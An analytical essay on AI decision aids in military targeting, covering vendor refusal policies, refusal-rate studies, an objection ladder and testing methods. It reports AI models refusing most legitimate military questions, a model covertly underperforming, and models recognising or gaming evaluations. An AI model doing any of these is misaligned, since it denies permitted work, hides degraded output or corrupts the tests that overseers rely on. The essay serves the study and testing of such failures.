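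Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent, ABC News reports, that the statute does not cover a company that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly. Her distinction between an open limit and hidden sabotage would apply equally well to an aid's behavior. The majority's reasoning suggests that even an open limit can count against a system's reliability. Judge Neomi Rao, who was in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A buyer worried about that opacity could reasonably accept a few known refusals but would want to test each one before relying on the aid.

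#### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes contract language that permits "all lawful purposes". It also lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The third is the most relevant to decision aids, but the contract only bars the system from taking over decisions that law or policy already reserves for a person. An aid that recommends targets to an officer would not violate that restriction.

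OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording but seems to have kept the technical means to stop a request. Its models run only in the cloud, and the company keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the layer of filters and monitoring software around a model. Anthropic had contractual restrictions but could not stop a request. For an officer waiting for an answer, a filter matters much more than a contract clause. A staff that uses such a system needs to know what the filters block, whether the vendor can change them during an operation, and whether a blocked request produces an explanation or only an error. OpenAI's account does not cover these points.

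### Open dissent without a veto

A third position is that the aid should act like a good staff officer, raising its doubts with the commander but never obstructing the commander's decision. A mistaken objection takes the staff a little time to read, whereas a mistaken refusal could hold up an operation, perhaps in every headquarters at once.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. In a headquarters, an aid following the code would tell the planner that no route met the commander's limits instead of quietly relaxing one of them. The code covers Microsoft's own models in general rather than military aids specifically,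 and the company had not yet used the draft in training when the article was published.

The weakness of a rule that lets a decision aid object but never refuse is that the aid would log its disagreement with an obviously criminal instruction and then help carry it out.

### A short list of refusals

The remaining position is that an aid should refuse a few acts no matter who asks. OpenAI's rules for its models combine such refusals with a strong default of following instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, organizes the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications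 within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about.

OpenAI calls this ordering a chain of command, but it doesn't follow military rank. If a software company built a targeting aid on such a model, the company would be the developer and the captain using the aid would be the user. A general would have no special authority unless the company's instructions granted it. The armed forces would therefore have to specify who may overrule a warning and make sure the aid could identify who was asking.

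Broad values also leave hard cases open, such as a ten-year-old entry that rests on one informant. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new spec close to its predecessor and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model how to handle hard ones.

The best argument for a short list of acts that an aid must always refuse is that some acts are wrong whatever the facts, and a buyer can inspect and test the list before a war. The strongest objection is that an aid can apply each item wrongly and an enemy can exploit it. If every aid refused to process a building with a red cross on the roof, the enemy would have a strong incentive to paint red crosses on its military buildings.

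This suggests that the list of instructions an aid should refuse should include only those that are wrong in themselves, such as an order to kill prisoners or to invent a confirmation. When whether an instruction is wrong depends on disputed facts, such as who is in a building, the aid should refer the dispute to people who can check.

### How often models refuse military questions

Many commercial models already refuse far more than a short list of requests. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions from US Army veterans to 31 public models. They sorted the replies into answers, refusals on safety or policy grounds, and deflections, in which a model answers only in generalities or changes the subject. In the few remaining cases, the model gave a blank reply or said it lacked the information. The table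 shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military language models and so benefits if general ones look unsuitable. They also chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the refusal rates don't show how often an officer would meet a refusal in ordinary work. However, the company also published an unfavorable result for one of its own military models, which refused 96.7 percent of the questions, almost the same rate as the general model it was built from.

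*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of models on military rules, found few outright refusals. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 percent of its questions, compared with about a quarter of EdgeRunner's questions. But the refusals tended to be on high-consequence subjects, such as when troops may engage or how to handle detainees. A low average refusal rate can therefore hide refusals when a staff most needs an answer.

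Neither test covers the newest models or shows what a military customer would experience. The California court record describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using Anthropic's commercial model rather than its government version. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Some unwanted refusals may be easy to remove in the same way.

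FitzGerald and colleagues want military models to never refuse a legitimate question. The goal is reasonable, but a model could meet it by complying with every request, including one to falsify a record. A buyer also needs to test the aid on requests it should refuse.

The reason an aid gives for refusing also matters, because an officer who receives a safety refusal when a detail is missing will look for another tool instead of supplying the detail. Some questions in another of EdgeRunner's test sets have no answer, such as one about the weaknesses of an unnamed aircraft carrier. The aid should hand that question back and ask which carrier the user means. Across the whole set, Claude 4.5 Opus cited safety for 77 percent of questions and a lack of information for 4 percent.

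### Why silent dissent is the worst case

When an aid refuses openly, the staff at least knows to do the work another way. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. If a planning aid did this, the commander would compare three courses of action without knowing that the aid had deliberately made one of them weak. The staff would blame the weakness on the option itself or on its own work.

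When disagreement affects a decision aid's work, the aid must say so. It may object and then do the job properly, or openly decline all or part of the job. It must not deliver less than its best and present the result as complete.

Refusal tests can miss a model that gives a vague answer instead of openly refusing. EdgeRunner's software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and sent only the matches to a second model for classification, so a vague answer without such a phrase would count as a normal answer. Strict demands for zero refusals could make the problem worse if developers train a model to avoid those phrases and it learns to be vague instead. No published result shows that this has happened in a military model, but a buyer who penalizes open refusals should also check the quality of the answers.

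### A ladder of objection

These positions are easier to combine than the public dispute suggests, because an aid can respond in steps and escalate only as far as the problem requires. In the earlier example of the building, the aid estimates a 92 percent chance that it is still a command post, and the commander requires somebody to check any estimate below 95 percent.

| Step | What the aid does | Who sees it |
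|---|---|---|
| Flag | Shows "not confirmed for ten years" beside the estimate | Everyone who opens the entry or receives a copy |
| State disagreement | When a planner ranks the building fourth, recommends holding it back until a new image arrives, and gives the reason | The planner and the officer in charge of the target list |
| Ask for confirmation | Before approval, asks for a choice: wait for the image, drop the target, or strike on present evidence | The approving commander and the military lawyer |
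| Record the objection | If the commander decides to strike, saves the assessment, the commander's reason and what was on the screen, then drafts the order properly | The commander and the lawyer at the time; investigators later |
| Refuse | Declines to write that somebody confirmed the building last week, but drafts the accurate parts of the order | The person who asked, the commander and the lawyer |

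At 97 percent confidence, the aid would normally raise the flag and do nothing more. If the building were an ordinary house, the lawyer would still need to see the remaining doubt, because that doubt legally counts in favor of civilian status.

After flagging a disagreement, the aid takes its objection to more senior people, because a planner in a hurry could otherwise dismiss it without the commander knowing. It does not send every flag to the commander, because the serious ones would get lost. The vendor is not in the table because it has no place in the decision.

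Once the aid has recorded its objection, it should defer. It should not keep arguing or draft the order slowly or badly, and it should raise the matter again only if the evidence changes.

Suppose the new image shows a clinic sign. The aid lowers its estimate, returns to the confirmation step and alerts the lawyer. It shouldn't refuse yet, because the sign could be a deception. Even a real medical facility can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to attack, though usually only after a warning. But if someone instructs the aid to plan a strike on the clinic because patients are inside, the instruction itself is criminal and the aid should refuse at once.

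The case is harder if the lawyer concludes that the strike would be plainly unlawful and the commander orders it anyway. Refusing to draft the order would give the lawyer's opinion more force than doctrine does, since lawyers advise and do not veto, but drafting it would help with what the responsible adviser has called a crime. Refusing seems the better choice, because officers can still write the order by hand, and each of them then has to face their own duty to disobey. The armed forces would have to adopt such a rule explicitly, and a commander could fairly argue that it gives too much weight to one lawyer's view.

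### Delay in combat

A commander under fire, like those on the Vincennes and at the Patriot battery, may not have time for any of this, and a request for confirmation at the wrong moment could get the crew killed.

The ladder therefore needs a short form for self-defense. The aid shows one decisive fact, such as "climbing, not descending", requires no response and records the rest automatically. In planned targeting, if nobody answers a request about a doubtful building in time, the sensible default is to leave the building off that day's target list.

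The delay in planned targeting depends mostly on how often the aid requests confirmation. Suppose one officer approves 1,000 targets in a day and each confirmation takes two minutes. If the aid requests confirmation for 5 percent of them, the officer spends 100 minutes on confirmations. At 40 percent, the officer spends more than 13 hours, and the staff will soon look for a way to switch the requests off. But if the database is very old, an aid that reports uncertainty accurately might need to flag 40 percent of the targets. The staff then need to correct the database before the operation, because approving the entries faster would only hide the problem.

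### Alarm fatigue

People stop responding to warnings that rarely matter. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that 85 to 99 percent of hospital alarms needed no clinical response, and that staff overwhelmed by alarms turned them down or off. Even an accurate aid can produce mostly false alarms when real errors are rare.

The ladder helps only if most doubts stay on its lowest step, where they interrupt nobody. The aid should also group warnings that share a cause. If 200 entries rest on the same outdated set of images, the officer in charge of the list needs one message about the images rather than a separate warning about each building. The wording of warnings should change with the evidence, because officers will soon stop reading a standard caution.

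These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. An aid that asks less often misses more errors. The commander should decide how often it asks, and should be shown how many bad entries would probably get through if it asked less. A vendor might prefer an aid that warns about everything, because the vendor could then point to a warning after any disaster.

### Cover and blame

When an aid's objections are kept on file, officers may also use its approval, or the lack of an objection, to justify a bad plan. That is another reason for the aid to list, beside each target, the checks it ran.

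A commander who overrules an aid also risks blame, because investigators will find its objection if the strike goes wrong. Knowing this, some commanders will follow the aid to protect themselves legally, which is a form of automation bias, and others will keep it away from difficult decisions. Their fear of blame is rational, since the law judges commanders on the information they had, which includes the aid's objection.

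Erasing the record of the aid's dissent would protect commanders at the expense of the people they might wrongly strike, and it would leave investigators guessing, as they were about what was on the Vincennes's displays. It would be fairer to record the aid's agreement as carefully as its dissent and to review both. A unit could then see how often its commanders were right to overrule the aid. Investigators should ask whether the commander's answer to the objection was reasonable. A commander who wrote "second informant, not in this system, saw officers there this morning" would be well protected, unlike one who wrote "noted" 300 times.

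## How the required behavior could be tested

A buyer can test most of this behavior before any officer uses the aid, by running prepared cases and setting a failing score for each requirement. The other tests need a staff working with the aid, because software that performs well by itself can still make its users worse at their jobs.

### Tests of the aid by itself

| Requirement | What the tester does | Score | Example of a failing result |
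|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Asks about past cases whose truth is now known, using only what the staff knew then | Gap between stated and actual frequencies; Brier score | Statements at 95 percent prove true less than 92 percent of the time |
| Flagging faults | Plants one fault in each of several hundred sound folders | Share of faults missed; share of sound folders flagged | The true miss rate could plausibly exceed 1 percent |
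| Independence from the commander | Repeats each case with no opinion, with a general in favor and with a general against | Average shift in the estimate; warnings left out | An average shift of more than 2 points |
| Dissent | Mixes cases that deserve an objection with cases that don't | Objections missed; needless objections | More than one due objection in 20 missed, or any hidden drop in quality |
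| Consistency | Runs each case 20 times | Share of cases in which the flag or recommendation changes | Changes in more than 5 percent of cases |
| Hand-back | Removes the deciding fact, or uses conditions the aid was not built for | Share handed back for the right reason; answerable questions handed back | Confident answers to more than 2 percent of unanswerable questions |

The failing marks are examples. The people who decide how harmful a wrong strike would be should set the real ones before they see any results.

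Testing **calibration** requires many cases. If an aid states 95 percent confidence about each of 400 buildings, it should be right about roughly 380 of them, though chance alone could put the count anywhere from about 371 to 388. A count of 360 would be a clear failure, but 36 out of 40, the same 90 percent rate, would prove little. Staffs mostly learn the truth about buildings that somebody had a reason to check, so the tester should also pick some buildings at random and have them checked. Recent cases are preferable because older ones may have appeared in a language model's training data.

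The faults a tester plants should copy errors that have happened or easily could. The tester can replace a recent image with an old one, add a reworded copy of an informant's report, or add a clinic to a public business listing while leaving the target folder unchanged. If the aid put the old building at 92 percent before the reworded copy was added, it should still do so afterwards. The test should also include an unaltered copy of every altered folder, because otherwise an aid that flagged everything would pass. The tester should plant some faults in the databases behind the aid. The correction for the school in Minab was in an unconnected system, and a test that gave the software a complete folder would have missed that gap.

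The aid must not have access to the test's answers. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) found that users could ask the planning assistant which threat was coming next, because it had access to the scenario file. The researchers added an instruction that forbade this, but how well it worked seemed to depend on the underlying model.

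Tests of whether a commander's preference sways the model have to separate that influence from the model's ordinary variation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, starts with a null test. It compares two samples from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings but counts them as one case, because answers to the same question tend to be wrong together.

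Suppose estimates rise by 3 points on average across 200 cases when a general wants to strike, and the individual shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points. The true average shift is probably between 1 and 5 points, so the general's preference affects the estimates, but the effect could be above or below the 2-point limit. With 800 cases, the range would narrow to about 2 to 4 points. The tester should score generals who want to strike separately from those who want to drop the target, since opposite shifts would cancel in a combined average.

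Tests of **dissent** have no ready-made correct answers, so a panel of experienced planners and a military lawyer has to decide beforehand which level of objection each case warrants. Many cases should warrant none. To check for silent dissent, meaning worse work on options the aid rated lower, the tester has the aid draft orders for both its highest-rated and lower-rated options. Judges then score the drafts without knowing which is which. Some lower-rated options are harder to plan, so officers should draft the same orders for comparison.

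**Consistency** runs show whether an aid misses the same faults each time. Suppose two aids each miss 10 percent of 300 faults. One misses the same 30 every time, and the other misses each fault on a random tenth of its runs. Running the second aid three times and keeping every flag would cut its misses to about 0.1 percent, but it would also produce more false alarms. The same method would not reduce the first aid's misses.

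**Hand-back** failures can look like ordinary helpful answers. Price and colleagues gave their assistant only a general description of a site. It still placed the main entrance on the north side, although a body of water lies north of the site. At other times it acknowledged that it lacked this information. When a user asked for more armed units, it said there were some, although its instructions listed only one. A tester should therefore ask each unanswerable question several times and word some of them to invite a yes.

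### What 300 faults can prove

If an aid flags all 300 seeded faults, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. An aid that missed 1 percent of faults would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of a perfect score. As a rule of thumb, when a test has no misses, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is 3 divided by the number of faults.

If 5 percent of 1,000 daily targets are flawed, there are 50 bad entries a day. At a 1 percent miss rate, the aid could miss one every two days, or 19 over a 38-day campaign. To lower the bound to one miss every 20 days, the tester would need to try about 3,000 faults on the aid and see no misses.

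One miss in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. The tester must not then add faults until the bound falls, so a plan that allows for one miss needs about 475 faults from the start.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of faults in the test. If the 300 consist of 100 old entries, 100 copied reports and 100 protected sites, a perfect score gives a bound no tighter than about 3 percent on the miss rate for each kind. It gives no bound for kinds of fault the tester did not plant. A tester should therefore take faults from real audits where possible and keep adding new kinds.

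### False alarms, thresholds and staffing

If the same aid wrongly flags 10 percent of the 950 sound targets, it raises 95 false alerts a day alongside 50 true ones, so about two in three alerts are wrong.

The test could easily hide this. With 300 faulty folders and 300 sound ones, the aid would produce 300 true alerts and 30 false ones, so an observer would find only one alert in 11 wrong. The aid is the same in both cases, but faults are ten times as common in the test. If only 1 percent of real targets were flawed, about ten alerts in 11 would be wrong. A buyer should therefore work out the expected mix of true and false alerts from the rate of bad entries in the actual database, once that rate has been measured.

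The next table compares three settings of an imaginary aid, from cautious to lenient. It assumes 1,000 targets a day, 50 of them flawed, and 20 minutes to check each alert.

| Setting | Bad entries missed per day | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 1% of faults, flags 10% of sound entries | 0.5 | 50 | 95 | 66% | 48 hours |
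| Misses 5%, flags 3% | 2.5 | 48 | 29 | 38% | 25 hours |
| Misses 20%, flags 0.5% | 10 | 40 | 5 | 11% | 15 hours |

If an analyst can check entries for eight hours a day, the cautious setting needs six analysts and the lenient one needs two. The lenient setting would be much more pleasant to use, but it would let through about nine more bad entries every day.

A headquarters with two analysts could still choose the cautious setting, but they would check only 48 of the 145 alerts. If unchecked targets come off the day's list, the commander loses 97 targets, of which about 64 are sound. That loss may be acceptable in a campaign with more targets than aircraft. If unchecked targets stay on the list, about 33 bad entries remain, and the aid's low miss rate does very little good. The commander should therefore set the threshold, the number of analysts and the rule for unchecked alerts together,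 since a vendor can't decide any of them.

### Tests of the staff with the aid

To find out whether an aid helps, a tester needs results from the staff alone, the aid alone and the staff with the aid, on the same kind of cases. If the staff with the aid do worse than the aid alone, they are probably overruling good alerts. If they do worse than the staff alone, the aid is hindering them.

That can happen even when most of the aid's advice is sensible. Price and colleagues, who worked with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), had ten people protect a simulated site from intruders and other threats, with and without their assistant. In the busy version, which had 14 threats, participants investigated 83.6 percent of them without the assistant and 67.1 percent with it. They resolved about 42 percent either way. Eye tracking showed that they spent roughly a fifth of their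 time looking at the assistant's text.

The participants were employees of the company that built the simulation, none had military experience, and the interface was a prototype, so the result doesn't show that planning aids harm trained staffs. The busy condition still belongs in the test, because in the quiet version the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The study also didn't test the aid alone or control when its advice was wrong.

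A fuller trial would randomly assign staffs to work with or without the aid, under two levels of time pressure. These could be 14 minutes of work per target, the earlier estimate for the first day against Iran, and 3 minutes, the earlier estimate for Maven's claimed capacity. Judges should score the results without knowing which staffs had the aid. The scores should include how often staffs followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice.

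An aid with a 1 percent miss rate would make about three mistakes on 300 faults, far too few to measure how officers respond to wrong advice. The tester has to plant more, but officers who meet an error every few minutes will stop trusting the aid and behave unlike a real staff. The test should therefore use many staffs and few errors per staff. For example, forty staffs that each meet two planted errors in a long session provide 80 observations. If the staffs catch half of the errors, the measured catch rate is accurate to within about 11 percentage points, or somewhat worse because a staff's responses to its two errors are not independent.

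Surveys can't replace these counts. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, writes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. That is fair for fatigue, but surveys can miss how much people rely on an aid. The students in Skitka's experiments underrated their aid and still followed it.

### Who has to test in the United States

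The defense act for fiscal year 2026 created a duty to test. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) reproduces the text, which requires the defense secretary to set up a team under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and sets these deadlines:

- **June 1, 2026:** the team exists.
- **January 1, 2027:** the secretary has named organizations to lead on particular uses of AI.
- **June 1, 2027:** the team has finished a standard framework for assessing models.
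- **January 1, 2028:** the department has assessed every major AI system with it.

It is unclear whether the department set up the team on time. The officer in charge also oversees the understaffed Responsible AI division that Oliverio described.

The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, compliance with ethical principles and time periods for validating models. The law lets the team decide what the standards contain, so the framework could include everything in the first table above or none of it. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, supports the department's work and affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies, but a targeting tool used by 40 people in one headquarters would not, even if many strikes depended on it.

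The same act requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI systems work and to set testing standards based on risk, according to Lawfare. Those rules could cover a fusion aid that falls outside the act's definition of a major system.

Thorough testing conflicts with the push to deploy quickly. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that the January strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, and that a new board can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. They argue that this could eventually slow adoption, because operators bypass systems they don't trust. Tests that involve only the aid would fit into the 30 days. Running 600 folders 20 times each makes 12,000 runs, which would take four hours at one minute per run with 50 running at once. A trial with 40 staffs would not fit, so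 a new model would first need a period of limited use.

#### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office also examines command software, and its latest annual report includes entries for the Global Command and Control System and the Army's command post software. That experience would apply to decision aids.

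In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) explains them as removing redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. An August letter from lawmakers to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites a different GAO count of 126 posts before the cuts. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173.

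GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programs. The lawmakers' letter adds that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track purchasing route. New software that reaches troops by that route might therefore never get an independent test.

The public can also see less. By the end of July, the department had taken the office's unclassified annual reports off its website and described this as a security measure. In August, the watchdog group POGO found that the department had removed only the links, and it republished the files.

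### In the Moment

Some decisions have no right answer to score an aid against. For these, In the Moment, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, measures how closely an aid's choices match those of a particular person. The program began with battlefield triage, in which a medic with too many patients must choose whom to treat first. Turek (2024), who works at DARPA, says the program defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the software.

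McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe the method in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Participants first work through scenarios that reveal how much weight they give to whether patients are to blame for the situation, whether patients belong to the participant's own unit, the participant's own safety, and searching for more casualties rather than staying with current ones. The researchers then show them the choices of several AI decision-makers, some set to match this profile and others not. The alignment score compares the person's choices with the software's. Kitware, one of the contractors, explains in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that a language model rates each option on these attributes and a separate calculation then picks one.

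Among 64 military medical personnel, closer alignment went with higher trust, but only weakly. The correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between an aligned aid and an unadjusted one, they picked the aligned one 85 percent of the time. Kitware reports that the second phase, on cybersecurity, aims to raise the share of decisions people delegate from 60 to 85 percent.

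Delegation is a risky goal for a decision aid because people might delegate just as gladly to a sycophantic aid, which would still score as a success. Matching an aid's decisions to a person's also needs legal limits. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so an aid should not copy a medic who puts the unit's own wounded first.

The method is still useful for the parts of staff work that depend on values. An aid could learn how much risk a commander accepts to gain a day, and rank routes accordingly. It should not learn what the commander wants to be true about a building. A tester could check both at once by changing the commander and confirming that the ranking of lawful options changes while every estimate of fact stays the same.

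### British and NATO work

Price and colleagues' trial is a good model in some respects. Dstl's advisers helped choose the threats, a Ministry of Defence ethics committee reviewed the plan, and the published paper includes the unfavorable results. British policy sets no calibration standard that such a trial could apply.

Price and colleagues cite a program at NATO's Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's development headquarters, that found significant efficiencies in drafting air plans. As with the American exercises, time savings don't show whether a tool objects or hands a decision back to the staff at the right moments. An alliance would also need to repeat the tests for each national database, since an aid that performs well on one country's records may do badly on another's.

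### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell a test from real work might behave better in the test, and there is good evidence that some models can tell. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested, including during a test for political sycophancy that the evaluators called "somewhat clumsy". Training may make models more likely to notice. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, on one set of scenarios that resembled its training material, that model went from mentioning being tested in 20 percent of cases to 80 percent during its later training.

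Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal in all six open models they studied that helped to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats. At its best, the signal correctly distinguished the benchmark question from the chat in more than 70 percent of pairs. Yet even weak signs of this awareness appeared in no more than 6.1 percent of any model's answers. Part of the signal may reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and chats rather than recognition of a test.

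It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like a test gave the same results as the rest. But OpenAI has published examples in which a model reasoned about how a test might score its answer, such as by searching it for certain keywords. That is another reason to score what the aid does with a target rather than whether its answer contains a cautious phrase.

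The best protection against an aid recognizing a test is to make test folders look exactly like real ones, with the usual typing errors and half-empty fields. The tester can also run the aid on copies of yesterday's real work, where its output can't affect a strike. Planting false entries in a live target list would be more realistic, but one could lead to a real attack. The tester should compare the results with audits of real entries. If an aid catches 99 percent of planted faults but 80 percent of real ones, the test was too easy, whether or not the aid recognized it.

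### Updates after acceptance

The model behind an aid may change after the aid passes a test. Kaplan describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The product name was the same, but in long conversations the mix of helpful and harmful behavior had flipped. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that testing a system once and then deploying it indefinitely no longer works.

The tester should therefore keep part of the test set secret and rerun it after every update. Comparing the old and new versions fault by fault makes small changes in performance visible. Suppose the old version missed three faults in 300, and the new one misses the same three and six more. If the update had made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either version, and all six would go against the new one about once in 64 tries.

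In Kaplan's experiments, training a small reasoning model on subtly harmful medical advice shifted its behavior steadily when its reasoning was off. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful. A hurried staff may well turn reasoning down to get faster answers, so the tester has to cover every setting the staff can use. Kaplan also found that a single overall score would have missed the change, because only some kinds of behavior changed. A unit should therefore keep a separate score for each requirement.

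### Secret data and plans nobody carried out

Outsiders can't repeat a test that uses classified folders, and vendors may not see the cases their product fails. A cleared tester can still publish the number of cases, the kinds of fault and the rates, which give an enemy little help. An unclassified set of similar cases would let vendors and researchers work on the same problems, as long as cleared testers check that aids rank similarly on both sets. Cleared testers also need access to secure facilities, and according to the lawmakers' letter, GAO found that the 2025 cuts restricted this access for DOT&E staff.

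Plans are harder to score than targets because nobody learns how a rejected option would have turned out, but staff can still check many of the claims inside a plan. A plan for the northern route may state that a bridge will bear a tank, that the fuel will last and that the enemy will still be south of the river on Tuesday. Staff can check all three even if the commander chooses the southern route. These checks would catch most errors of fact, but they don't show whether the idea behind the plan was good. The best available ways to judge the idea are a war game against an opponent who wants to win and a panel of judges who don't know which plans came from software.

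### Logs and review in service

Testing has to continue in service because the real faults will differ from the planted ones. A useful log would record:

- the version and settings of the model, and which databases it reached
- the evidence it used, with dates
- its estimate, its warnings and the checks it did not run
- what appeared on each screen, when, and whether anyone opened it
- what the officer decided, and why
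- what later turned out to be true

The last item requires reviewers to check entries that raised no alert, because those include the missed faults, though reviewers naturally study the alerts. In the earlier example, the cautious setting leaves about 855 entries a day without an alert. Suppose reviewers get a fresh image of 20 of these each day, chosen at random. If they find no bad entries among the 600 checked in a month, fewer than about 0.5 percent of unflagged entries are bad, which could still mean four a day. Random checks of this size would reveal a serious failure but could not confirm a miss rate of 1 percent.

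Reviewers can do better by checking the entries most likely to be faulty. If nearly all bad entries are among the 100 oldest, using the same 600 checks only on those would reduce the possible number of bad entries to about one every two days. A few checks of the other entries would test that assumption.

Units also need somewhere to report the faults they find, because a fault in one headquarters probably exists in every other that uses the same aid. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defense act includes a section on a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Reports will help only if somebody outside the unit has the authority to act on them. Before the aid is fielded, that person and the commander should agree on what result would lead them to withdraw it, such as the aid missing two protected sites in a month, and on how the staff would work without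 it.
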